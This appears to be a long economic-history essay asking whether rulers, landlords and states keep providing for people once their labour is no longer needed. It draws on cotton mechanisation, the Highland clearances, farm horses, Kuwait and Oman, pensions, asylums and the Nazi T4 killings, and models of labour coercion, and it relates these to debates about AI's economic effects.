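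Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, object that neither result fits the change in wages. If workers had been leaving faster than growers stopped needing them, growers would have had to offer higher wages to those who remained. Instead, the real wage for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton did.

Grove and Heinicke estimated the supply of and demand for pickers in twelve cotton states over those years. The hand-picked crop shrank by an average of 9.3 per cent a year. They attribute half or more of this decline to machine harvesting, whose cost fell by about 4 per cent a year, and up to 26 per cent to higher pay outside farming. The government also reduced the need for labour by paying growers to take land out of cotton under a programme called the Soil Bank. In the programme's four years, hand picking fell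 by more than one and a half times the usual amount.

The exact shares are less certain than the direction. When Grove and Heinicke left crop yields out of the demand side, as Peterson and Kislev had done, the machines' share dropped to 10 per cent. Grove and Heinicke's estimates of the effect of outside pay are imprecise, and in one version have the wrong sign, partly because outside pay and cotton yields rose together. Peterson and Kislev's figures have a more basic weakness, because their study starts in 1930, eighteen years before any company sold the machine commercially, and they estimated the cost of machine picking in the early years from the cost of harvesting wheat.

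Both sides may be right about different decades. The economic historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade when workers were pulled away and the 1950s as one when they were pushed out. Mississippi lost about 391,000 people through migration in the 1940s, many of them to the army and war industries, and Jerome shows how the resulting rise in labour costs drove Delta planters to invest in machines and research. Hornbeck and Naidu (2012), in *When the Levee Breaks*, similarly found that after the Mississippi flood of 1927, the counties that lost Black workers mechanised more than their neighbours.

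The cotton-picking machine was partly a response to workers leaving. Those who stayed gained bargaining power while labour was scarce, then lost it when the machine reduced the need for their work. The cotton South is therefore a less clean experiment than it first appears, because the workers' departure helped cause the fall in demand for labour, though the pickers still in the fields in 1955 had not caused it.

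### Between the old care and the new

Some planters kept their workers even after machines became cheaper. In the Delta states in 1949, machine picking cost 9.4 cents a pound and hand picking 11.8, yet workers went on picking much of the crop by hand for years. One reason was that planters still needed many workers for weeding until chemicals replaced them in the late 1950s. Another seems to have been a sense of obligation. A study of Delta plantations in the 1950s, which Grove and Heinicke quote, found that some operators let their workforce shrink through departures and deaths instead of dismissing anyone.

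Once planters had machines and chemicals for the whole season, their workforce could shrink abruptly. The owners of the Wilson plantation in Arkansas told Alston and Ferrie that theirs fell from 10,000 to 100 in the early 1960s, almost within a single year. Planters who kept some workers often paid them only wages. According to the Mississippi Secretary of State, this freed planters from any duty to supply food, clothing and housing. In These Times' *Creating and Maintaining the Plantation World in the Mississippi Delta* adds that new minimum wage laws in the 1960s gave planters another reason to mechanise.

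The federal government had paid for much of the research behind the machines, but it gave almost nothing to the people who lost their work. Petitions for retraining and moving assistance failed, although workers who lost jobs to foreign trade later received both. Some of the displaced workers went north, but others stayed, which Grove and Heinicke think may help explain why the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country. People with more schooling were more likely to migrate, so those who stayed often had the fewest prospects.

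Planters had once worried about losing their workers to the North. That changed after a demonstration of the mechanical cotton picker on the Hopson plantation in Mississippi, according to *They Wished We'd Go Back to Africa, but Chicago was Close Enough*, an extract from Nicholas Lemann's history of the migration printed in the Los Angeles Times. Once word of the demonstration spread, white people in the Delta almost immediately began to see Black migration as a solution.

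Civil rights gave planters a second motive. According to an article on the History News Network, they now had to deal with workers whom they no longer needed and who could vote. *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore*, a chapter on plantation workers in the 1960s, argues that southern officials designed welfare and development policies to make Black residents leave, and that hundreds of thousands had left by the middle of the decade. Some who stayed and joined the civil rights movement lost their livelihoods in reprisal. In the care model this is negative goodwill, and planters could act on it with little loss to themselves because the harvest no longer depended on these workers.

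Public welfare grew in the same years, partly because planters had lost interest in blocking it. In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, a review of Alston and Ferrie's book, Collins suggests that planters may even have wanted the government to take over their obligations to old and poor workers. Most of the War on Poverty's money also went to northern cities, which gave people another reason to leave the South. But the pressure to create the programmes came from northern liberals, civil rights activists and a growing number of Black voters. Nearly 40 per cent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

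The new aid was limited at first, and local officials controlled much of it. Each county decided whether to offer food stamps, and recipients had to buy them, so families that had lost their cash income often could not afford them. Officials in some states had also long adjusted relief to the demand for harvest labor. Louisiana and Georgia were among the first to refuse aid to mothers of children aged seven and over whenever they presumed the mothers could work in the fields.

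Care improved when politicians had other reasons to provide it. In 1969, eight of the twenty-four senators from the former Confederate states and Kentucky backed a more generous food stamp programme. Seven of the eight came from the upper or border South, where plantations and Black populations were generally smaller. Ballantyne notes that these senators also supported making aid conditional on low-paid work. The eighth, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, had courted Black voters privately before his election in 1968 and campaigned openly against hunger afterwards.

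Workers' material support and their freedom did not rise and fall together. Many workers lost a house, credit and a patron within a few years, and public benefits did not quickly replace what they had lost. But Grove and Heinicke also conclude that mechanisation probably helped Black Americans in the long run, because it weakened planters' interest in segregation and in blocking civil rights laws. Planters who needed labour had reason both to shelter their workers and to keep them from finding support elsewhere.

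### Clansmen, kelp workers and sheep

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands needed their people in several ways before they stopped needing them. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, a chief's power depended largely on how many men he could bring to a fight. He let land to tacksmen, often his relatives, who sublet it to smaller tenants and led them in war. A chief could accept a low rent from a family with three grown sons because the sons could fight for him. Many clansmen believed that long settlement gave them a right to remain on clan land, but Scots law did not recognise this right.

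After the Jacobite rising collapsed at Culloden in 1746, Parliament disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' hereditary courts. The old bond between chiefs and clansmen had already begun to weaken, and it took decades more to end. In 1737 the Duke of Argyll had offered leases on some of his islands to the highest bidder. Until the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, landlords continued to benefit from having tenants who could serve as soldiers. They raised regiments for the British army, which won them commissions and favour in London, and gave land to families who supplied recruits. The Sutherland estate raised a regiment from its tenants in 1799 and began large-scale evictions within ten years.

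Commercial sheep farmers had been moving north since the 1760s, offering rents that small cattle-keeping tenants could not match. Landlords cleared the inland glens to make room for them, but on the west coast and in the islands they still needed the people they moved. Workers there cut seaweed and burned it to make kelp, an ash that glass and soap makers bought for its alkali. When war cut off alkali supplies from Spain, the price of kelp rose to a peak of about £20 a ton. The workers received a few pounds of this and the landlord kept most of the rest. Many landlords settled families on shoreline plots too small to live on, so that they had to make kelp to pay their rent.

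After the war, imports of Spanish alkali resumed, and chemists found cheaper ways to make alkali from salt. By the 1830s the price of kelp had fallen to a small fraction of its wartime peak. The families remained on their tiny plots, living mostly on potatoes and falling behind with the rent, while sheep farmers were still willing to pay for the land. In the inequality about a ruler's promise, the yearly gain from keeping the tenants had shrunk, while the gain from removing them had not. Landlords began to clear some of the coastal settlements they had filled a generation earlier.

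### From restricting emigration to paying for it

The emigration laws show how landlords acted on the same question before and after their interest changed. Around 1800 many Highlanders wanted to leave for North America. Landlords needed them to work kelp and serve in regiments, and the Highland Society, which landowners dominated, sent Parliament reports on the dangers of emigrant ships. The Passenger Vessels Act of 1803 limited how many passengers a ship could carry and required more food and, on larger ships, a surgeon. Fares rose steeply, and many poor families could no longer afford the crossing.

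There was a humane reason for the act, since the ships were dangerous. But Charles Hope, the Lord Advocate responsible for it, admitted in a letter the following year that he and his colleagues had also meant it to discourage emigration indirectly. In the same period, Parliament paid for Highland roads and the Caledonian Canal, partly to give people work at home.

By the 1820s landlords wanted people to leave rather than stay. In 1826 Maclean of Coll paid for about 300 people, most of the population of the island of Rum, to sail to Nova Scotia, and then let the island as a sheep farm. His agent told a parliamentary committee that some of them had not wanted to go. Parliament repealed the passenger restrictions in 1827 and brought back milder ones the next year. When blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846 and the years after, other landlords sent people overseas on a larger scale. John Gordon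 of Cluny shipped nearly 3,000 people to Canada from Barra, South Uist and Benbecula, and witnesses described men hunting down those who tried to hide.

Highland landlords as a group therefore reversed their position, as their interest would predict. It is harder to follow one landlord through both stages, because the fall in kelp prices had bankrupted many of the old families, and Gordon had bought his islands only around 1840. Part of the reversal thus came from new owners who had never made the old bargain. Opinion had changed too. In 1803 many politicians still saw a large population as a source of strength, but by the 1820s many agreed with Thomas Malthus that the poor were too numerous. Landlords who paid for passages could tell themselves they were helping, and some emigrants did prosper.

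Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, on Skye, spent so much on feeding people during the potato famine that he ruined himself, even though his tenants were no more useful to him than Gordon's were to Gordon. But he could not keep up the relief for long, and protection that depends on one man's conscience eventually also depends on whether he has the money to continue it.

### Horses

Writers who worry about people losing their economic use often compare them to horses. The Department of Agriculture counted between 26 and 27 million horses and mules on American farms in the late 1910s. By 1950 it counted fewer than 8 million, and by 1960 about 3 million, a fall of nearly 90 per cent. These figures leave out horses in towns, which cars and lorries replaced sooner.

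Horses and mules were as strong as before, but once tractors were available, they ate too much to be worth keeping. When these animals were most numerous, their feed took up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. A farmer who bought a tractor could sell the crops his team would have eaten, just as a Highland landlord could rent a sheep farmer the land where his tenants grew their food.

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, uses this history as a warning. In its account, some horses survived because a few remained useful and because people liked them. Ranchers still wanted horses for handling cattle, and others wanted them for racing, showing and riding. As Americans grew richer, more could afford a horse for pleasure, and a 2017 industry survey estimated that the country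 had about 7 million horses.

The page also describes a "massive upsurge in death". Slaughterhouses did take many unwanted horses, but the number of farm horses could have fallen almost as fast without them. It shrank by about 5 per cent a year between the late 1910s and 1960. If horses lived for twenty years on average, about 5 per cent would have died each year anyway, and owners only needed to stop breeding replacements.

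Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so their numbers don't fall just because a protector stops needing them. A planter or landlord who no longer needed his workers still had them and their families on his land, which helps explain why so many turned to eviction and emigration. In other respects people are much better placed than horses. They can learn a new trade, save money, move to a city and ask others for help. Displaced cotton workers eventually had votes, and some had relatives in Chicago who could take them in. People also owned the tractors, so much of what farmers saved on horses went to other people.

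The comparison is more useful for showing what affection can do when animals are no longer needed for work, because owners were fonder of some animals than others. Mules had done much of the ploughing in the cotton South, but few people kept them for pleasure. American farms had nearly 6 million mules in the 1920s, while recent farm censuses have found fewer than 300,000 mules, donkeys and burros combined.

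## People provided for although their work was not needed

Kuwait's rulers keep most citizens out of poverty without needing their work. Oil brings in most of the state's income, and pumping it takes few people. According to KUNA's *Kuwait forecasts $31.9bln fiscal deficit in FY'26-'27 budget* (2026), the government expected 12.8 billion dinars from oil in that fiscal year, out of a total revenue of 16.3 billion. It planned to spend 76 per cent of its budget on salaries and subsidies, the two main ways oil money reaches citizens.

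### How Kuwait shares its oil money

About 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, according to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). They work shorter hours than people in comparable private jobs and earn 40 to 60 per cent more. Energy subsidies cost the state 7 per cent of GDP. The state also gives families a house or a plot of land with an interest-free loan, although more than 105,000 families are still waiting for theirs.

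Many of these government jobs probably exist mainly to give citizens an income. The government spends over 31 per cent of GDP on wages, yet the IMF finds that its services are less effective than those of its neighbours. It would have to employ some of these people anyway, as teachers or police officers.

Foreigners do most of the private work in Kuwait. *11,700 new residency violators in Kuwait during 2025* (Usama, 2026) reports official counts of 1.66 million private-sector work permits and 773,300 domestic-worker permits. Kuwait has only about 1.5 million citizens (*Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, The National, 2026).

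Kuwait's provision for its citizens has so far survived a severe shock. Early in 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during a six-week war and cut Kuwait off from its oil customers. Saeed's *Lower oil income widens Kuwait's 2025-2026 fiscal gap* reports that the deficit grew and that the government underspent mainly on projects. Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026) reports that it was still subsidising basic goods in July. By September the emir had allowed the treasury to borrow from the savings fund for future generations, according to MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026). But the IMF estimates that the state's investment authority holds assets worth more than six years of GDP, so the rulers have not yet had to choose between their citizens' comfort and their own.

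### The bidun and the migrants

The same rulers treat other residents very differently. The bidun (Arabic for "without") are stateless people, many from families that did not register as citizens around independence in 1961. *The Bedoons of Kuwait*, a 1995 Human Rights Watch report, describes how the state treated them for decades as citizens in almost every respect and repeatedly promised them citizenship.

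In 1985 the Kuwaiti government began to apply the law on foreigners to the bidun and took away nearly all their earlier rights. The next year it dismissed state employees who had no valid passport, unless they worked for the army or the police, according to Human Rights Watch. Bidun soldiers kept their jobs because they were useful, but this protected them for only a few years. Human Rights Watch writes in its *World Report 1993* that bidun had made up most of the army and police before Iraq invaded in 1990. After the liberation, Kuwaitis accused the bidun as a group of helping the occupiers, although Iraqi forces had killed many bidun for resisting. The army and police took back only a small fraction of the bidun who had served in them.

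Human Rights Watch estimated that there were about 300,000 bidun by the mid-1990s, more than half of them in exile because Kuwait would not let them return. Those who remain live in slum-like settlements on the edges of cities, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Without Citizenship*. Most of their children cannot attend free government schools, though Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* notes an exception for some whose father or grandfather served in the army or police. The bidun have little chance to leave. In 2024 the authorities stopped issuing them travel documents except in exceptional circumstances, according to Amnesty's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2024*.

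Oil prices fell sharply in 1986, a year after attackers tried to kill the emir, so the government had both financial and security motives for turning on the bidun. It did not turn on its citizens, although they cost more and had done less of the soldiering. The two groups shared a language, a ruler and often a family, and were separated by citizenship rather than usefulness.

Migrant workers are the hardest case to explain by usefulness alone. Kuwait's private economy would stop without them, yet a migrant needs his employer's permission to change jobs and, since July 2025, to leave the country. The interior ministry can deport him on vague grounds without appeal. Kuwait deported nearly 40,000 foreigners in 2025, according to Semafor's *Kuwait deports thousands of foreign workers in nationality crackdown* (2026). The care model partly explains this, since an employer can replace one migrant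 with another from abroad. It does not explain why citizens whose work the state needs less receive so much more.

### Do oil states leave their citizens in poverty?

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them.

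The claim is wrong for Oman. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) reports that 159 of every 1,000 children born there in 1971 died young, but by 2010 the figure was 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. The claim is also wrong for Saudi Arabia, where some citizens are poor but most have access to free schools and hospitals, and life expectancy is well above 75. Venezuela fits better, at least since its economy collapsed in the 2010s. A survey by Venezuelan universities in 2021 put about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty. But the country had lived on oil for decades before the collapse without such poverty.

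Irwin and colleagues describe a real incentive, and some oil states do act on it. Equatorial Guinea earned about as much resource income per head as Oman between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Its president's circle kept most of the money, and 109 of every 1,000 children still died young in 2010.

Most statistical studies also link resource wealth to worse health and schooling. Eibl and Hertog point out that many of these studies are flawed because they compare oil states with other countries at the same GDP per head, and oil raises GDP long before it pays for clinics. An oil state therefore looks worse than a country that grew equally rich through industry, even if oil has made its people healthier than they would otherwise have been.

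### Fear of revolt

Oman had oil money for several years before its people benefited much from it. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found oil in the mid-1960s, hated debt and thought education dangerous. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people. In 1968 he gave 75 per cent of his budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

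By then Said was fighting a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. The rebel leaders wanted to overthrow him and the other Gulf monarchs. Many of the rebels had joined because they were hungry, and they could see people in neighbouring oil states growing richer. When a second movement attacked towns elsewhere in Oman in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Within days, Qaboos ordered schools and clinics. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and public spending more than doubled in the first year. Oil revenue was large enough for army spending to rise too.

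The threat worked because people close to Said feared that he would bring them down with him, and they had the means to remove him. The threat alone did not change his mind. The case is also complicated because the ruler changed at the same time as the policy, and British advisers had long urged both Said and his successor to build hospitals.

Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea on countries around the world. They compared each country where an organised movement tried to take over the central government with a weighted mix of countries that faced no such movement but had previously followed a similar path. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison countries in the fifteen years after the threat began. Results for primary schooling were mixed. They found no consistent improvement in poorer countries, where rulers could not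 easily afford both soldiers and schools. There was no consistent improvement where rebels wanted to secede either, since better clinics do little to satisfy people who want their own state.

Gulf rulers responded more quickly to the uprisings of 2011. Within months of the fall of Tunisia's president, Saudi Arabia announced programmes worth about $130 billion, including half a million homes and 60,000 new security jobs. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, and free staple foods for over a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. Oman promised 50,000 jobs after protests in the port of Sohar. Oil sold for over $100 a barrel at the time, so fear of unrest probably explains the timing of these measures better than their size.

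Some of that generosity later shrank. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in 2016, after oil prices fell, and restored them seven months later when the cuts proved unpopular. It introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. This fits Eibl and Hertog's view that brief protests seldom have lasting effects, whereas an organised movement can. Responding to unrest with small gifts may even make matters worse, as Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a little of the oil income can trigger conflict, while sharing much of it can prevent conflict.

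The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on AI and economic power, accepts that Gulf rulers built welfare states because they feared revolt, but doubts that such concessions last.

### Why the threatened sometimes give people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, give a reason why concessions may fail even when rulers are frightened. People can seldom organise a revolt, perhaps only during a bad harvest or just after a lost war. When they can, the elite will promise them almost anything. But everyone knows that the danger will pass and that the elite will then have no reason to keep its promises.

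A simplified version shows when a promise is enough. Suppose the elite can hand over at most T in a year and will do so only in years when people could revolt. Such years come with probability q. As before, δ is the weight on next year compared with this one. If a revolt would be worth R to the people after its costs, they accept the elite's money as long as

T × (1 + δq / (1 − δ)) ≥ R.

Let T be 10, R be 50 and δ be 0.9. If people can threaten revolt every other year, the payments are worth 55 to them, more than the 50 they would get from a revolt, so they don't rebel. If they can threaten it only one year in ten, the payments are worth 19, and they revolt while they can. The elite could offer them the vote instead. If voters would then award themselves 6 every year, the vote is worth 60 to them, which is also more than a revolt. The elite pays far more than it would like, but its members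 keep their property and their lives.

In the model, people who can threaten revolt all the time may get welfare without democracy, whereas people who can only rarely threaten it need the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, with its large and permanent socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. In Britain, Earl Grey told Parliament that he was extending the vote to prevent a revolution. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that English constituencies near the farm riots of 1830 were more likely to elect supporters of his reform.

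Elites may also have extended the vote for reasons other than fear. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that much of the elite itself gained from a wider electorate, because politicians then had to compete by offering clean water and paved streets instead of favours to a few. States also widened the vote after wars in which they had needed mass armies, as Britain did in 1918. In those cases the vote was a reward for being useful, even if it later protected people who were no longer useful.

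The model also takes for granted that an elite finds the vote hard to take back. Kuwait shows that this need not be true.

### Parliaments, princes and small numbers

Kuwait has had an elected National Assembly, on and off, since the early 1960s. *The Wages of Oil* (2014), by the political scientist Michael Herb, compares Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates. Emirati rulers face no strong parliament, so they could build an economy around business and foreign workers, and their own families profited from it. Kuwaiti citizens, most of whom live on state salaries, used their assembly to defend those salaries and to resist development that would benefit others.

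Emirati citizens receive well-paid public jobs, housing and land, although their country has no parliament with the power to make laws. This suggests that generous provision doesn't require such a parliament, at least where oil income per citizen is very high. A parliament may matter more for how secure these benefits are than for how generous they are.

The emir suspended Kuwait's assembly in May 2024, and the government then began taking away citizenship on a large scale. At least 50,000 people had lost it by January 2026, according to Semafor, or roughly one citizen in thirty. Most were women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. Statelessness Fund's *Citizenship stripping in Kuwait* reports that thousands became stateless and lost health care, schooling, jobs, property rights and pensions. Even a billionaire lost citizenship in a round of decrees in October 2026, according to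 The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

The government says that these people had obtained citizenship by fraud or held a second nationality, while rights groups say it has also targeted opponents. The interior minister himself has argued that the assembly blocked earlier such attempts, which is good evidence that it had protected people. But the arrival of a new emir in December 2023 and the budget deficit may also have contributed. The assembly's protection was also narrow. It was sitting in 1985 when the government began to strip the bidun of their rights, and the bidun could not vote for its members.

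Gulf states can more easily afford to be generous because they have few citizens, but the comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows that money per head does not produce generosity. The small number of citizens may better explain why Gulf states exclude others from citizenship, because each new citizen would reduce everyone else's share.

Rivalry within ruling families has probably helped some citizens too, because princes who compete for the throne or for ministries need followers and can win them with jobs and contracts. But Eibl and Hertog expect these rivalries to have little effect on general welfare, because the family can settle them by sharing money among its members. Oman is a partial exception, since Qaboos took power from his father in 1970 and then won support by providing schools.

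### Pensions

Retired people in rich democracies are the best evidence that states can keep providing for people whose work they no longer need. A state gains little from the work of most 80-year-olds, yet wealthy countries spend about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions on average, and Italy spends about 16 per cent. In the United States, the poverty rate among people aged 65 and over fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 10 per cent in 2000. Engelhardt and Gruber (2004), in *Social Security and the Evolution of Elderly Poverty*, estimate that rising public pensions can explain all of the fall since 1967.

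Retired people have several advantages that Kuwait's bidun lack. They can vote, and they do so more often than the young. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with half of those under 25. Retired people have also paid contributions all their working lives, so a cut looks like a broken contract even where the law allows it. Younger voters have reasons to support pensions too, since they expect to grow old and many would otherwise have to support their parents.

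It is unclear which of these advantages matters most. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) found that democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and age structures spend similar shares of GDP on pensions, which counts against voting as the main cause. Bismarck's Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 partly to weaken the socialists, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would suggest. But dictators, and the officials and soldiers they depend on, also have parents and expect to grow old, which could be another reason they provide pensions.

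Pensioners' votes have not prevented every cut to their pensions. In 1980 the British government began to raise the basic pension in line with prices instead of earnings. Although pensioners voted throughout the next three decades, the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. The government restored the link to earnings in 2011. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when it could no longer borrow and its lenders demanded savings.

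Pensions also depend on today's workers, who pay for them. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger the taxpayers and soldiers it still needs. Retired people thus show that a person can be safe after he stops being useful, as long as others in his group are still useful.

### From the York Retreat to the crowded asylum

Mental patients had fewer advantages. Most could not vote or organise, few healthy people expected to join them, and many had lost touch with their families. Good treatment depended largely on the convictions and funding of those who ran the asylums.

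In 1790 a Quaker named Hannah Mills died in the York Asylum, where staff had refused to let other Quakers visit her. William Tuke, a Quaker tea merchant, raised money for a better institution, and the York Retreat opened in 1796 with room for about thirty patients. Its staff used no chains and little other restraint. They gave patients work, walks and tea parties, and encouraged self-control by treating patients as capable of it. In 1813 Tuke's grandson Samuel published a book about the Retreat that made its method famous, and reformers in Britain and America asked governments to offer the same care to the poor.

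Governments built the asylums, but made them much larger than the Retreat. An act of 1845 required every English county to provide one. The average county asylum held about 300 patients in 1850 and more than 950 in 1900, by the sociologist Andrew Scull's count. American superintendents agreed in 1851 that no asylum should hold more than 250 patients, but raised the limit to 600 in 1866. By 1955 American state hospitals held about 559,000 people, and some hospitals had more than 10,000 patients each. A doctor with several hundred patients could not know them as well as the Retreat's staff had known theirs. Locked wards and routine replaced conversation, and many patients stayed until they died.

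Humane care was harder in large asylums, but still possible. In 1839 John Conolly abolished mechanical restraints at Hanwell, an asylum near London with more than 800 patients. The more basic problem was that local taxpayers wanted asylums to be cheap, while other institutions wanted to send people to them. From 1874 the British treasury paid four shillings a week towards each pauper in an asylum, which gave workhouses a reason to transfer their old and confused inmates. Superintendents kept praising moral treatment in their annual reports while their wards filled with people nobody expected to recover.

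The early asylums were also less successful than they claimed. Pliny Earle, an American superintendent, showed in the 1870s that his colleagues had counted patients as cured each time they went home, including one woman who "recovered" six times in a year. The asylums therefore declined less than their reported cure rates suggested.

Patients did some useful work on asylum farms and in laundries, which lowered the cost of keeping them. Their work could also keep them in the asylum longer, since a superintendent had little reason to discharge a patient who worked well.

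The First World War showed how weak asylum patients' claim on resources was. In England and Wales, their yearly death rate roughly doubled during the war, to about 20 per cent in 1918. In Germany, where food was scarcer, the historian Heinz Faulstich estimated that some 70,000 more patients than normal died of hunger and its effects. No government ordered these deaths. Food had become scarce, and in the care model scarcity can be enough to end care for people who depend on goodwill alone.

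### The T4 killings

In October 1939 Hitler signed a note, backdated to the start of the war, that authorised doctors to kill incurable patients. His officials ran the programme, later named T4 after its address, from a Berlin villa at Tiergartenstrasse 4. They had asylums fill in a form for each patient with the diagnosis, the length of stay, the type and quality of the patient's work, and whether anyone visited. Medical assessors who had never met the patients marked the forms with a plus for death or a minus for life. By August 1941, staff at six killing centres had gassed 70,273 people, by the programme's own count. Its statisticians calculated that these deaths would save the state about 885 million marks over ten years.

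About 30,000 of the victims' files survived in the archive of the East German secret police, and historians gained access to them after 1990. Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and colleagues compared about 3,000 of them with those of patients who had survived. Capacity for work distinguished the two groups most clearly. Patients whom the asylum described as productive were much more likely to live, while a hereditary diagnosis, which Nazi propaganda stressed, made less difference. Length of stay and the amount of nursing a patient needed also mattered.

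Asylum staff did not always record patients' abilities accurately in the files. Some directors at first thought the forms were for a labour draft, so they understated the abilities of their best workers in order to keep them, and thereby sent them to their deaths. From 1940 the programme killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work, because hatred of Jews outweighed any value their work might have had.

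Relatives of the murdered asylum patients grew suspicious when they received false death notices, some of which gave appendicitis as the cause of death for people who had no appendix. A few judges and Protestant church leaders complained in 1940, mostly in private. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from his pulpit. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could also kill disabled workers, wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old. This gave healthy listeners a stake in the patients' safety, just as younger voters have a stake in pensions. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany, and three weeks later Hitler stopped the gassing of asylum patients.

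Historians disagree about how much credit Galen deserves. The programme had nearly reached its planned total of about 70,000, and many of its staff soon went to occupied Poland to help run the death camps. But the regime clearly worried about public feeling during the invasion of the Soviet Union. It left Galen alone because it feared losing the support of Catholics in his region, although it executed three priests in Lübeck who had passed on his sermons.

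The protests did not end the killing. Doctors went on murdering disabled children, and several of the centres used their gas chambers to kill concentration camp prisoners who were too ill to work. Asylum staff killed adult patients less visibly than before, with drugs and starvation. In all, about 200,000 patients died in the German Reich, most of them after August 1941. In November 1942 the Bavarian interior ministry ordered asylums to give more food to patients who did useful work and less to those who did not, many of whom starved.

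## Leaving, and competition between rulers

Hardly any of the patients whom German asylums starved could have left, and no other country was asking for them. The Nazi government wanted Jews to leave, and until October 1941 it let them emigrate after taking most of their property. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss these refugees, and nearly all said their countries could accept few more. Well-known scientists found posts abroad far more easily than shopkeepers who had lost their savings.

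The chance to leave and competition between rulers tend to protect the same people, because rulers let in the people they compete for. Neither protects the old, the sick or the very poor. The chance to leave also does not win people better treatment from a protector who wants them gone, as many Highland landlords did by the 1820s.

### How an employer chooses between pay and force

A protector who wants to keep his people can treat them well or make it dangerous to leave. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can do both, with serfs, slaves and other forced labourers in mind.

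The employer decides how much to spend on force, such as guards, weapons or a friendly court. He also offers the worker a payment if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. He cannot fine her, because she owns nothing. She can refuse the offer, but he will hurt her before she gets away, so refusing is worth her outside option minus the force. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Working harder is unpleasant for her but raises the chance of success.

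Force lowers what the worker will accept, and each extra unit of it lets the employer cut the payment for success by one unit. His average saving depends on how often the work succeeds. A cut of 2 saves him 1 on average if the work succeeds half the time, and 1.8 if it succeeds nine times in ten. An employer who wants hard work therefore gains more from force, because hard work succeeds more often. Force also gives him a reason to demand more effort, because each success now costs him less.

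In the model, an employer uses less force on workers who have somewhere better to go. Such workers are expensive to reward, so he settles for less effort and makes fewer payments, which means he saves less by using force to reduce them. Greater demand for labour has the opposite effect. When the crop sells for more, each success is worth more to him, so he wants more effort and spends more on force to get it.

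An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose a worker who succeeds with probability a bears an effort cost of 10(−ln(1 − a) − a), and using force g costs the employer g²/20. The employer then chooses as follows.

| Value of success | Outside option | Chance of success | Force | What the worker ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 62% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 8 | 64% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
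| 40 | 10 | 71% | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 15 | 67% | 6.7 | 8.3 |

When the worker's outside option falls by 2, she loses 2.2, because the employer also uses more force. She is also worse off when the crop becomes more valuable and nothing else changes, because her labor is then more useful to the employer.

A worker's usefulness can thus both protect her life and lead others to take away her freedom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that the employers who use the most force may pay the most, which fits evidence that some forced labourers earned nearly as much as comparable free workers.

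In the model, a runaway's outside option also depends on who takes her in. Let γ be the chance that she ends up with another employer who uses force. Her outside option is then the wage in free employment minus γ/(1 − γ) times the usual level of force. The amount subtracted equals the usual level of force if γ is a half, and nine times that level if γ is nine tenths. Even in a country with many separate estates, a serf may have almost no choice if every lord treats runaways the same way.

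Workers in this position have reason to learn trades they could practise elsewhere and to avoid getting better at the work their employer wants. But the model leaves out competition between employers for these workers. Each worker already belongs to an employer, who has to stop her from running away but never has to attract her.

### Serfdom after the Black Death

When plague kills a large part of the workforce, less grain reaches the market, so its price may rise and employers gain more from forcing the survivors to grow it. But towns and free farms are short of workers too, so a runaway can earn more there. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, scarcity increases force if, and only if, its direct effect raises the value of what workers produce by more than it raises their outside option. In the table, the crop is worth 10 more in the last row than in the first, and the outside option is 5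 higher, so the employer uses more force, although the worker still ends up better off.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour itself caused serfdom and slavery. Where land is plentiful, landowners who compete for free workers bid wages up until little is left for themselves, so they gain a great deal from a law that ties peasants to the land. Such a law would gain them almost nothing where people are plentiful, because wages there are already close to subsistence. Domar added that the government had to be willing to act in the landowners' interest.

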